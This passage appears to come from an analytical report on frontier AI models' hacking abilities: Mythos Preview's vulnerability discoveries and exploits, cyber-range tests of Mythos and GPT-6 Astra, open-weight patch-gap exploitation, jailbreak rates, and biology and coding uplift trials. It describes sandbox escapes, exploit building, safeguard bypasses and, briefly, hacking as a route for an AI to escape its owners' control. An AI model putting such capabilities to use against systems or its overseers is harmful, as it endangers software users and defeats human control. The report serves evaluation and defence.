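Earlier measurements of AI hacking mostly relied on benchmarks built from known flaws. Mythos Preview scored so highly on these benchmarks that they no longer measured much. A model may also simply remember the answers, because it learns from internet text and people write about known flaws online. When the team asked Mythos Preview to exploit some old flaws in the Linux operating system, it sometimes referred to published walkthroughs. A model can't remember the location of a flaw that nobody has reported, though it can remember thousands of similar flaws, as can an experienced human researcher. The same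 reasoning applies to two later results in cryptography. Researchers at Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on a new digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affects any system in use.

New flaws of the kind the team concentrated on, errors in how a program uses memory, are also easy to check. A standard testing tool detects when a program accesses memory it shouldn't, which quickly rules out invented flaws. Anthropic had earlier sent Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, 112 reports from a previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all were real.

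### What the model found, and what it couldn't exploit

The oldest flaw had been in OpenBSD for 27 years. OpenBSD is an operating system common in firewalls and routers, and its developers are known for their attention to security. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could use the flaw to crash it repeatedly. It was the most serious flaw the model found in OpenBSD in about a thousand runs, which cost less than $20,000 altogether and turned up several dozen other problems. The run that found it cost under $50, but as Carlini and colleagues point out, nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed.

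Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a code library used by nearly every major service that handles video, for 16 years. Researchers have long tested FFmpeg by feeding it millions of randomly generated files and watching for crashes, but neither this testing nor people reading the code had found the flaw. The team doesn't rate it as critical and thinks an exploit would be hard to build.

Neither of these flaws gives an attacker control of anything, but Mythos Preview found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that does. With no human help after the first request, it wrote an exploit that lets a stranger on the internet take complete control of a server running a common file-sharing service. This was partly luck, because the defences that normally stop such attacks did not cover that piece of code.

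The model had less success against Linux. It found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not managed to exploit any of them, because Linux has several layers of defence. It did write nearly a dozen exploits that combine flaws to give someone with an ordinary account on a Linux machine full control of it.

Mythos Preview did far better than its predecessors in a test on about a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone may read. Each model got one try at each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where outside data comes into a program. The team graded the worst crash from one to five, with five meaning that the model could take over the running program. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level three once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level five on ten different, fully updated targets. That is a success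 rate of about one in 700, but an attacker who can make 7,000 attempts doesn't need a high success rate.

The other comparison used flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla had since fixed. Opus 4.6 had turned these into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, counting successful attempts rather than separate flaws. A month earlier, the company had written that its best model was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking, and attributes the change to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision.

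### Were there really thousands?

Carlini and colleagues also wrote that they had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, almost all still secret because they had not been fixed. Outside contractors had checked 198 of the reports by hand and agreed with the model's severity rating for 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues reached the figure of thousands by assuming that the remaining reports were equally accurate.

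Critics objected to extrapolating from 198 reviews. The sample is large enough that, if the team had chosen the reports at random, the true rate of agreement would very probably be within five percentage points of 89%. But Anthropic sends its reviewers the most severe-looking flaws first, so the reports they had seen may not resemble the rest.

Later reviews help test the extrapolation. Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for the organisations with early access, aims to repair important software before attackers have a similar model. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), by 22 May reviewers had examined 1,752 reported flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. Of these, 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% were both real and that severe. If the same share holds for all 6,202 reported flaws with such a rating, nearly 3,900 are real and that severe.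 The claim of thousands therefore looks right, although the model's severity ratings are often too high.

Claude models exaggerate the severity of flaws most at the top of the scale. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) compares its models' ratings with those of outside security firms for 1,868 flaws up to 2 November. Overall, they agree on 88%, much as in April. But of the 302 flaws that the models called critical, the firms agreed on only 170 and downgraded most of the others to high. The share of flaws that reviewers confirm as real, now 94.2%, also needs a little care. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*, it includes flaws that a project's maintainers, the people who look after its code, don't intend to fix. It also includes duplicates, which are not zero-days if the maintainers already know about the original flaw.

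### The protections that were off

Marcus was right that the Firefox test ran with protections switched off. The exploits worked against a stand-in for one part of the browser, without the sandbox that normally isolates a web page from the rest of the computer. This is a serious gap between the test and a real attack. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, a single severe flaw is usually not enough to compromise Firefox, so attackers generally have to combine several to get through its layers of defense.

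Both models faced the same weakened target, so Mythos Preview's 181 successes against Opus 4.6's 2 are still good evidence that it writes exploits far better. But because the target was weakened, the result is hardly any evidence that Mythos Preview can take over a Firefox user's computer.

Carlini and colleagues also report building a web page that attacks a visitor's computer through a fully protected browser and gives the attacker access to the core of the operating system. But people helped the model with the later stages, and the details were secret, so outsiders had to rely on Anthropic's account.

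A test with published rules followed in May. Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, built a benchmark from 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs web pages' code in Chrome and several other browsers. This time, V8's own sandbox was on. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview got past the sandbox and took control of the V8 process for 21 of the 41. No other model did this even once under the standard set-up. Anthropic ran its own models, but Lee and Brumley checked the results.

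These were old flaws, and the models were given the fix for each one, so the test doesn't show that Mythos Preview could have found them by itself. Memory could also explain some of the successes, but not obviously all of them. In one case the model used an approach that Lee had once discussed privately with another expert and dismissed as too complicated. Nothing about that approach was public. In a real browser, the exploits would have given an attacker control of only a single tab, with further defences still in the way. So Marcus's objection has less force now than in April, but it still applies to anyone who treats a browser exploit as control of the whole computer.

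### What happened to Firefox

Mozilla provides the best evidence from outside Anthropic, because acting on the reports took a lot of work. In 2025 it usually fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in Firefox. It fixed 25 in January 2026, more than 60 in each of February and March, and 423 in April. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort. A company is unlikely to have its engineers write hundreds of fixes for flaws that don't exist, even if it might repeat a partner's exaggerations in a press release.

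Of the 423 flaws Mozilla fixed in April, it attributes 271 to Mythos Preview in a single release, Firefox 150, and rates 180 of those as high severity. Outsiders reported another 41. The remaining 111 are split roughly equally among flaws Mythos Preview found that were fixed in other releases, flaws found by other models, and flaws found by older methods. By this count, Mythos Preview found a little over 300 of the 423.

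However, the number of flaws found also depends on how hard people look. Mozilla had built a system that gives AI models a file to search, has them produce a test case for each suspected flaw, removes duplicates and passes the rest to engineers. Using Opus 4.6, the system was already finding serious flaws before Mythos Preview arrived. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Rob Wiblin compares the monthly figures and concludes that both the system and the new model made a large difference. Wiblin hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, produced by a nonprofit that gives career advice and takes AI risk seriously.

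The Firefox count also provides little information about exploits, because Mozilla rates a flaw as severe when it shows symptoms that attackers can often use, and generally doesn't try to build the attack. After human researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox in a particular way several times, Mozilla changed the browser's design to prevent that whole class of attack. Its records show that the models repeatedly tried the same route and failed.

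The curl project, which develops a very widely used tool for transferring data, found fewer flaws than Mozilla. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported that a scan with Mythos Preview found one genuine vulnerability, of low severity. Curl is much smaller than a browser, and people had already searched it intensively, including with AI tools. One scan doesn't refute the Firefox result, but it suggests that finding many flaws depends partly on how many earlier searches have left behind.

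### Can cheaper models do the same?

AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, tried some of Anthropic's showcase examples on small, cheap models and reported that these "recovered much of the same analysis". How much this shows depends on what the models were given. Fort explains in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that AISLE gave them only the function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained the flaw, some explanation of what it did, and often a hint about what to consider. The models had no tools and couldn't run anything.

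Under these conditions, all eight models found the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs eleven cents per million tokens (the word fragments AI companies bill by). Only one of the eight fully worked out the subtler OpenBSD flaw, and another classified the code as safe. Fort, who founded AISLE, says the results are an upper bound on how well the models would do if they had to search a whole program without hints.

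A reader then gave one of the models the corrected version of the FreeBSD code, and it reported a flaw there too. Fort repeated the test with six models, running each three times on each version. The models reported a flaw in all 18 runs on the flawed code, but also in 12 of 18 runs on the repaired code. They were therefore only 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw when there was one as when there wasn't. A likelihood ratio that low makes a model almost useless for searching a large program, where nearly every function is sound.

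Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, set a harder task in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five models, three of them leading commercial ones, the whole file containing each flaw and no hints. Each model had eight tries per flaw, and none fully identified either the FreeBSD or the OpenBSD one. They did better, though still not reliably, when given only the relevant function.

Eight tries are too few to show that only Mythos Preview could have found these flaws. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries has a 92% chance of failing eight times in a row, and Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD. The instructions and tools around the model also make a large difference. In Semgrep's whole-file test, Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw every time. The same model found it in three runs out of three when Vidoc Security, another security company, used a workflow that divides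 code into chunks for review. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found it in none of its runs with that workflow.

In *System Over Model*, Fort answered the complaint about hand-picked code with a new experiment. The models received complete files, and a simple program had them describe each file, search it for flaws and then review their own findings several times. Six models, most of them small, found the FreeBSD flaw in 13 of 18 runs and gave a false alarm on the repaired file in only 1 of 18. The likelihood ratio rose from 1.5 to 13, mostly because the models' work was better organised.

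Fort then ran one of OpenAI's cheapest models over the entire core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, and got hundreds of suspected flaws. He and his AI coding assistants examined the 30 to 40 most promising, and several were real and new, including a memory error that had apparently been there for 26 years. The experiments together cost less than $100 in model fees. Fort doesn't report that the cheap models found the OpenBSD flaw this way, and they didn't write any exploits. AISLE's full system is a more serious competitor. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, a later count of public records, Fort credits AISLE and Anthropic with three FreeBSD flaws each in the same release cycle.

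The results of these experiments conflict less than the companies' headlines do. Cheap models can find many serious flaws if someone builds a good system around them and sorts through the false alarms. They do badly when given only a bare instruction, and Mythos Preview evidently needs less help. In the spring of 2026, its lead was largest in writing exploits. AISLE did not test whether the attacks suggested by the small models would have worked.

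### If one model isn't special

Many people used AISLE's results to argue that Anthropic had exaggerated. The results do weaken the claim that one model changed everything, but they may also be a reason to worry more about large-scale cyber damage.

If only Mythos Preview could find such flaws, Anthropic could keep the model away from attackers, watch how its partners used it, and give defenders a head start. No company could do any of this if anyone could download a model that finds them for a few dollars. Wiblin similarly argues that if OpenAI's GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview, the ability is spreading faster than people thought, which calls for a stronger response.

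If cheap models could already find serious flaws and attackers did little with them, finding flaws probably wasn't what had been holding attackers back. The harder steps would have to be later ones, such as writing reliable exploits and getting past defenders. But the absence of visible disasters in the months after the announcement has several other possible explanations, including attacks that nobody has noticed.

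How cheaper models affect someone's estimate should therefore depend on which ability has become cheap. Cheap flaw-finding helps both attackers and defenders, but defenders can fix the flaws they find. Cheap exploit-writing would be worse, and the replications provide little evidence about it. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at Mythos Preview's level to be widely available within six to twelve months, a window that opened in November.

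### How this differs from older tools

Kapoor and Narayanan find older automated tools reassuring, and the best example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds random input to another program until something breaks. Carlini and colleagues also find this precedent encouraging. They recall that people once feared fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but say fuzzers are now an essential part of defence. They expect language models to follow the same path eventually, after a rough transition.

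Models can do several things that fuzzers can't. A fuzzer detects crashes, so it misses flaws that don't cause one, such as a login page that lets the wrong person in. Mythos Preview found a number of these flaws, some of which gave strangers an administrator's powers. Mozilla says that fuzzing seldom finds ways out of Firefox's sandbox and that AI covers this area much more thoroughly. A fuzzer also stops at the crash, leaving a skilled person to turn it into an attack.

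This last difference affects flaws that already have a fix. The patch gap is the time between the publication of a fix and its arrival on users' machines, during which attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws and had it pick the 40 that looked most exploitable. It produced working exploits for more than half of those it tried. One of the more complicated exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000, where a skilled researcher would traditionally have needed days or weeks. So when defenders find and fix a flaw with AI's help, people who update late are in slightly more danger from it for a while.

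The argument from fuzzers also assumes that defenders can keep up with repairs. Mozilla could, and companies that fix their own code seem able to as well. Anthropic says they repaired more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7. But much open-source software depends on volunteers, and some of them asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629, or about one in eight. Some maintainers may have fixed flaws without announcing it. Still, the precedent is more reassuring about a browser with a paid security team than about a small library that thousands of other programs use.

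### Claims in sealed envelopes

Anthropic couldn't publish unfixed flaws without helping attackers, so it published hashes of its reports on them. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash or write a different document with the same hash. When Anthropic reveals a report, anyone can calculate its hash, compare it with the published one, and confirm that the report existed when the hash was published.

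The April announcement contained fifteen hashes for claims that included exploits against web browsers and a way past a smartphone's lock screen. Anthropic promised to reveal each document within 135 days of telling the software's makers about the flaw. Wiblin takes the hashes as a sign of confidence, since the company would lose credibility if it couldn't back up the claims. That seems fair, but a hash doesn't show what a document contains, and Carlini and colleagues admit that the files could be empty.

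Outsiders waited a long time for evidence they could check. In April, VulnCheck, a firm that tracks software flaws, found 40 public records of flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers, only one of which named Project Glasswing. Anthropic opened a larger ledger of hashes on 22 May, and in June VulnCheck noted that only 1,596 of 23,019 suspected flaws had reached maintainers. In August, the podcast Open Source Security (2026) was still asking where the Glasswing flaws were. The ledger did not change until the project was almost five months old, when Anthropic added a batch of new findings, Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

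By 2 November, the ledger had grown to 7,349 entries, and Anthropic had published details of flaws in Linux, FreeBSD, the database PostgreSQL, the office software LibreOffice and many other programs. Two of the named flaws are in OpenSSL and wolfSSL, libraries that protect internet connections. Billions of devices use wolfSSL, and the flaw there would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The affected projects have since published security advisories that back up many of these findings, so the evidence for those no longer comes from Anthropic alone.

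The documents behind the original fifteen hashes were all still sealed in mid-July, and the dashboard doesn't link its entries to the hashes. Some of the flaws it names fit the April descriptions. One described a critical error in checking certificates that had become public the morning the descriptions were published. This was probably the flaw in Botan, a cryptography library. A flaw in Firecracker, software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart, closely matches another description, and a FreeBSD flaw that gives ordinary users full control may match a third. These matches are guesses, and only the sealed documents could confirm them. Nothing on the dashboard resembles the browser exploits or the lock-screen bypass, which are among the most alarming of the fifteen. The dashboard covers only open-source projects, so a flaw in a phone maker's private code wouldn't appear there.

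The evidence so far supports Anthropic's claim that important software contains many real flaws, but its claims about the most dramatic exploits are less well supported.

### "Almost any computer on Earth"

A few days after the announcement, Wiblin described Mythos Preview in a video as "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the phrase, and the reasoning he then gave shows where the claim moved from evidence to inference.

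He had started from Anthropic's report that the model could find major zero-days in all the important browsers and operating systems. That seemed to him similar to what the best state hacking groups can do, and those groups can, with effort, break into any ordinary person's or company's devices. He concluded that the model could probably do the same, given enough time and computing power and some help from Anthropic's staff.

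| Claim | What it rested on |
|---|---|
| The model finds serious flaws in major browsers and operating systems | Demonstration, which software makers' fixes have since confirmed in many cases |
| It turns some of them into working exploits | Demonstration for FreeBSD; mainly Anthropic's word for browsers |
| It is about as capable as a top state hacking group | An analogy between some of the group's skills and the model's |
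| It can break into almost any computer | The analogy, plus the assumption that the model can combine its flaws against every kind of defence |

On reflection, Wiblin saw several problems. Apple designs iPhones to resist attack, and only the best state-level attackers have shown that they can break into them remotely. Anthropic hadn't released enough information to confirm that the model could get into up-to-date Windows, Mac and Linux machines. Even if it found major flaws in all three systems, it might not be able to combine enough of those flaws to break in. Wiblin didn't mention a counterexample in Anthropic's own report, where the model failed to exploit any of the Linux flaws it could trigger remotely.

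None of his inferences was silly, but each one added a chance of error. If there were three, each 80% likely to be right given the ones before, the conclusion would have only about an even chance of being true. The word "can" made this easy to miss, because it makes a prediction sound like a report of something that has happened.

Wiblin revised his view no further than the evidence required, and he still thinks that AI has become a huge issue for computer security and that many organisations need to respond. One reader who works in defence against intrusions commented that the model could cause serious trouble without being able to get into everything, if attackers who use AI act faster than an understaffed security team can react.

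### Which fears the evidence bears on

The evidence bears most on large-scale cyber damage. It shows that AI systems can find serious flaws in widely used software, and that in early 2026 at least one could turn some of them into working attacks. The need for expert labour used to limit both. Anthropic says that engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning, though it doesn't say how often this failed. Slow repairs in open-source projects also matter, because damage becomes large only if it spreads faster than people can fix the flaws.

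This should substantially raise the estimate of the risk for anyone who had thought such abilities were many years away. For people who expected them around now, the news is mainly how abruptly exploit-writing improved. These searches provide little evidence about whether attackers could get past alert defenders or keep essential services down for long, because the team worked on undefended copies of software. The UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated networks come closer to addressing that question.

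Finding an error in a video library is only indirect evidence about mass-casualty misuse, since it doesn't show that a model could help somebody make a pathogen. But Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvement rather than special training, which is some reason to expect that dangerous skills in other fields could also appear without anyone aiming for them. Only tests in biology can show whether they have appeared there.

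An AI system trying to escape its owners' control would need to break out of whatever contained it, so hacking skill is relevant to the fear of losing control. Mythos Preview found a flaw in the kind of software that isolates cloud programs from one another, though it couldn't turn the flaw into a working exploit. But each of these searches began with a person asking for flaws, so they are evidence of capability and almost no evidence of propensity. The model's behaviour when nobody had asked it to attack anything is separate evidence.

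The likelihood ratio for human extinction is still close to one, even though outside firms have confirmed roughly 6,000 flaws.

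## Controlled tests: simulated networks and randomised trials

When Anthropic's researchers searched real software for flaws, they chose the targets and decided when to stop. In a controlled test, the testers fix the task and the definition of success beforehand, give the same task to several models (or to people with and without a model), and repeat it often enough to count the failures. If earlier models failed at the same task, a later model didn't succeed just because the task was easy. But the testers usually have to use a target that is simpler than a real one.

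Some controlled tests measure what a model can do by itself. Others measure uplift, meaning how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the tools they already had.

### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for testing attacks. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. A model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from finding the machines on it to taking over all of it. AISI estimates that this would take human experts about 20 hours.

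Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the simulated attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026). It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. Counting steps was useful because every earlier model would have scored zero on finished attacks alone.

AISI also uses capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could solve the expert-level ones before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview solved 73% of them. Each puzzle tests one skill, but an intruder in a company's network has to link dozens of steps across many machines.

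Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a success rate. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Even if the two versions were equally good, the later one would beat the earlier one by at least this margin nearly one time in five.

AISI concluded from its April test only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had given it access. The test range had no defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms in a real company.

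### A network with no planted way in

AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber-defence agency, reviewed the design, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). The designers had left a weak route for models to find in earlier ranges but left none in Zero Energy, so a model could get in only by a route they had missed.

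Two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times out of 11 and GPT-6.2 Astra 12 times out of 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. The median successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. (The five hours in the headlines was the fastest single run.)

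GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all twelve runs, which is unlikely to be luck. A model that gets in three times out of four, on average, would have only about a 3% chance of doing so twelve times in a row. The runs are strong evidence that Astra reliably beats Zero Energy, but because they all attacked that one network, they are much weaker evidence about how many others it could beat.

The models got in by forming hypotheses about the network, testing them and building their own tools. AISI found this striking and had not seen it in its ranges before. It makes the result harder to attribute to memorisation of known attacks.

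Two conditions of the test limit what it shows. AISI switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards, whereas someone using the public version would first have to get past its refusals and filters. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no passwords, but they started roughly where an intruder would be after gaining a foothold in the company. Sol failed on the same range, so the extra access can't explain the success by itself, but the test covers less of the break-in than AISI had planned. The next version will separately test an attacker outside the network and one with a foothold, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

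Zero Energy had automated security controls but no team watching for intruders and responding, so the result is no evidence that the models could stay hidden, keep their access or do real damage on a live network. The range is also smaller than most company networks and has no cloud services or real users. Thesis9 points out that size can make an attack easier or harder, since a larger network has more ways in but takes longer to search. Of the six steps from a flaw to a catastrophe, Zero Energy tests the first two well and the fourth, getting past defenders, only in part.

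### What a defender can change

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) gives some idea of how much an active defender matters. Claude Opus 4.6 attacked simulated networks, sometimes undefended and sometimes defended in real time by another AI model. On an undefended company network, the attacker gained full control of 11 of the 13 machines in a little over four hours. With a defender on the same network, one attack captured 6 machines in twelve hours, and another captured 11 in under five hours. On a second network, the defender kept the attacker out of every machine, and the attacker spent the last six hours trying to get around it.

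The defender made almost no difference in one case and prevented the whole attack in another, and a handful of runs can't show which outcome is typical. Mythos Preview had also already surpassed this attacker, and in at least one experiment the defender had half an hour to prepare before the attack. Still, these results are a good reason not to assume that a success rate on an undefended range would hold against a company with a competent security team. Many schools, hospitals and small firms have no such team, and for them the undefended range may be more realistic.

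### What OpenAI's "Critical" rating means

OpenAI grades its models' dangerous abilities under its Preparedness Framework, in which "Critical" is the top level. A model reaches that level in cybersecurity if, with no person helping, it can discover zero-days of every severity in many of the hardened systems that society depends on, and write working exploits for them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish against a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

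In August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model was at this level. GPT-6 Astra later became the first model to receive the rating, and GPT-6.2 Astra received it in November. The rating describes a model's capability, not the likelihood of a disaster. SecurityWeek reported that OpenAI has to add safeguards before releasing a model with this rating.

AISI thinks that Zero Energy supports the rating, and the result fits the second criterion fairly well, although the extra access makes "from start to finish" a little generous. The evidence on the first criterion is more mixed. In OpenAI's own tests, SecurityWeek reported, Astra found two zero-days by itself, broke out of a browser's sandbox and separately gained full control of a hardened operating system. Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in security, set GPT-6 Astra challenges on real software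 and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the Hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but that neither model solved any of the Elite ones. That is some way from breaking into "many" hardened systems, but a model needs to meet only one of the criteria. (The difficulty labels are only a rough guide, because Astra solved 30% of the Medium challenges, fewer than of the Hard ones.)

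How worrying the rating is also depends on the safeguards. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra refuses 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for Sol. Someone who made eight attempts would have an even chance of getting at least one through if the attempts were independent, but they are not, and OpenAI can watch for people who keep trying and close their accounts. OpenAI also offers a version of Astra that refuses fewer requests, but only to security workers it has approved.

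### An open model and the patch gap

None of this control is possible with an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that hold what the model learned in training. Anyone with enough computing power can then run a copy and modify it. The research group Epoch AI tested whether GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, could exploit the patch gap.

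Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tried to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources. They tested GLM 5.3 on the six versions of Firefox that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. For each version, it could use only what was public on the day of release, including fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. It had up to 48 hours to build a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker. It succeeded against all six versions, using about $1,000 of computing per version, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours.

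Marcus's objection to Anthropic's Firefox test doesn't apply here, because GLM 5.3 had to get past Firefox's normal protections.

The six successes in six attempts were not independent, so they are weaker evidence of reliability than they look. The attacks on the most recent versions all combined a flaw revealed by a fix with a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla has since repaired the second flaw, which should make similar attacks harder. The $1,000 also excludes the cost of preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 in total on the Firefox work, partly to build a realistic test environment, and a real attacker would have to pay at least some of that as a one-time cost.

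Ament and colleagues spent about as much on similar attacks against Google's Chrome browser, and all of them failed. They don't treat this as strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open model might have succeeded.

In an earlier test of the patch gap, Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, according to Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*. Anthropic counted success on each fix, whereas GLM 5.3 needed only one usable fix in each release. Anthropic's exploits also let an attacker run their own code, while the Epoch test required only reading a file. The result therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview is worse than GLM 5.3.

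The Epoch result is more relevant to what attackers can do now than a more impressive result from a closed model would be. When AISI tests a closed model with its safeguards off, its testers see much more than an outsider can get, but with GLM 5.3 there is hardly any difference. Ament and colleagues met no refusals from any company that hosts the model. They had described their work as a security exercise, but an attacker could say the same.

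In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and benefits from the comparison. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which sells no models, also ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability in its own September assessment.

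Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared GLM 5.3 with closed models on an index of cyber tests. If the 6-7 month lag continued, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra around the middle of 2027, and the developer couldn't withdraw it once people had copies. The lag may not continue. AISI also found that open models were closing the gap, but cautioned that this didn't show whether they would reproduce the sudden jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

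Open access also helps defenders, who can use GLM 5.3 to check their own software. Ament and colleagues do not say whether attackers or defenders gain more. They advise keeping fixes private until they are ready to release, and then releasing them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, which may be too slow when a model can build an exploit in under two days.

### Novices in a laboratory

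Researchers usually use harmless laboratory work that needs similar skills as a proxy for mass-casualty misuse. In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran the largest public trial of this kind. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks they worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they worked with doesn't cause disease. Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group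 had produced them.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but because so few people succeeded, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI greatly reducing the success rate or more than doubling it.

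Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks turned out to be harder than that. They calculate that the trial therefore had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. So if AI doubles the odds, the trial had a 64% chance of finding no significant difference (that is, none too large to put down to chance), compared with about 95% if AI makes no difference. This gives the negative result a rough likelihood ratio of two thirds, so someone who thought a doubling was 50% likely should now think it about 40% likely. For a tripling, the same calculation takes 50% down to about 22%. The trial is good evidence against very large uplift from the models of mid-2025, but only weak evidence against modest uplift.

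Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the group with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with AI also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps across the four tasks that followed a basic skills test, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the group with AI. When they pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

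Participants in the trial didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, which are some of the hardest parts of a real attempt by a novice. The trial also gives no evidence about trained biologists with bad intentions, who might get more out of a model because they can tell when its answers are wrong.

Models have improved a lot since then. Participants had GPT-5 only for the last two weeks, and OpenAI's Astra models came more than a year after the trial. Better models would probably remove some of the obstacles, such as the wrong genetic sequences and materials that the models often suggested in one task. But both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people learn some laboratory skills more easily by watching than by reading, and a model that knows more biology won't necessarily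 teach those skills better. They warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) describes a cheaper design, in which novices did all their work on a computer. Ten people with no scientific background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, and 47 with a scientific or technical background and programming experience did longer coding tasks. This kind of study collects many answers from few people, so it can detect smaller effects on knowledge, but it doesn't test whether anyone could keep cells alive.

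### Experienced programmers

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured uplift among people who were already experts. In early 2025, 16 experienced open-source developers provided 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, split up so that each would take an hour or two. METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval about 2% to 40%).

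METR began a larger trial of more than 800 tasks that August. METR (2026) reported that tasks now took less time with AI, though neither group's result rules out a small slowdown.

| Trial | People | Effect of AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, summer 2025 | 153 novices | Success 0.79 times as likely | 0.24 to 2.62 times |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 experienced developers | Tasks took 19% longer | about 2% to 40% longer |
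| METR, from August 2025 | 10 of the same developers | Tasks took 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, from August 2025 | 47 new developers | Tasks took 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

The real speed-up in the second trial was probably larger than the measured one. METR explains that some developers and tasks dropped out of the comparison, and that the speed-up among those could be much higher. Developers who find AI very useful have a reason to avoid a trial that forbids it half the time. This makes the design less useful as AI improves, and METR is changing its methods.

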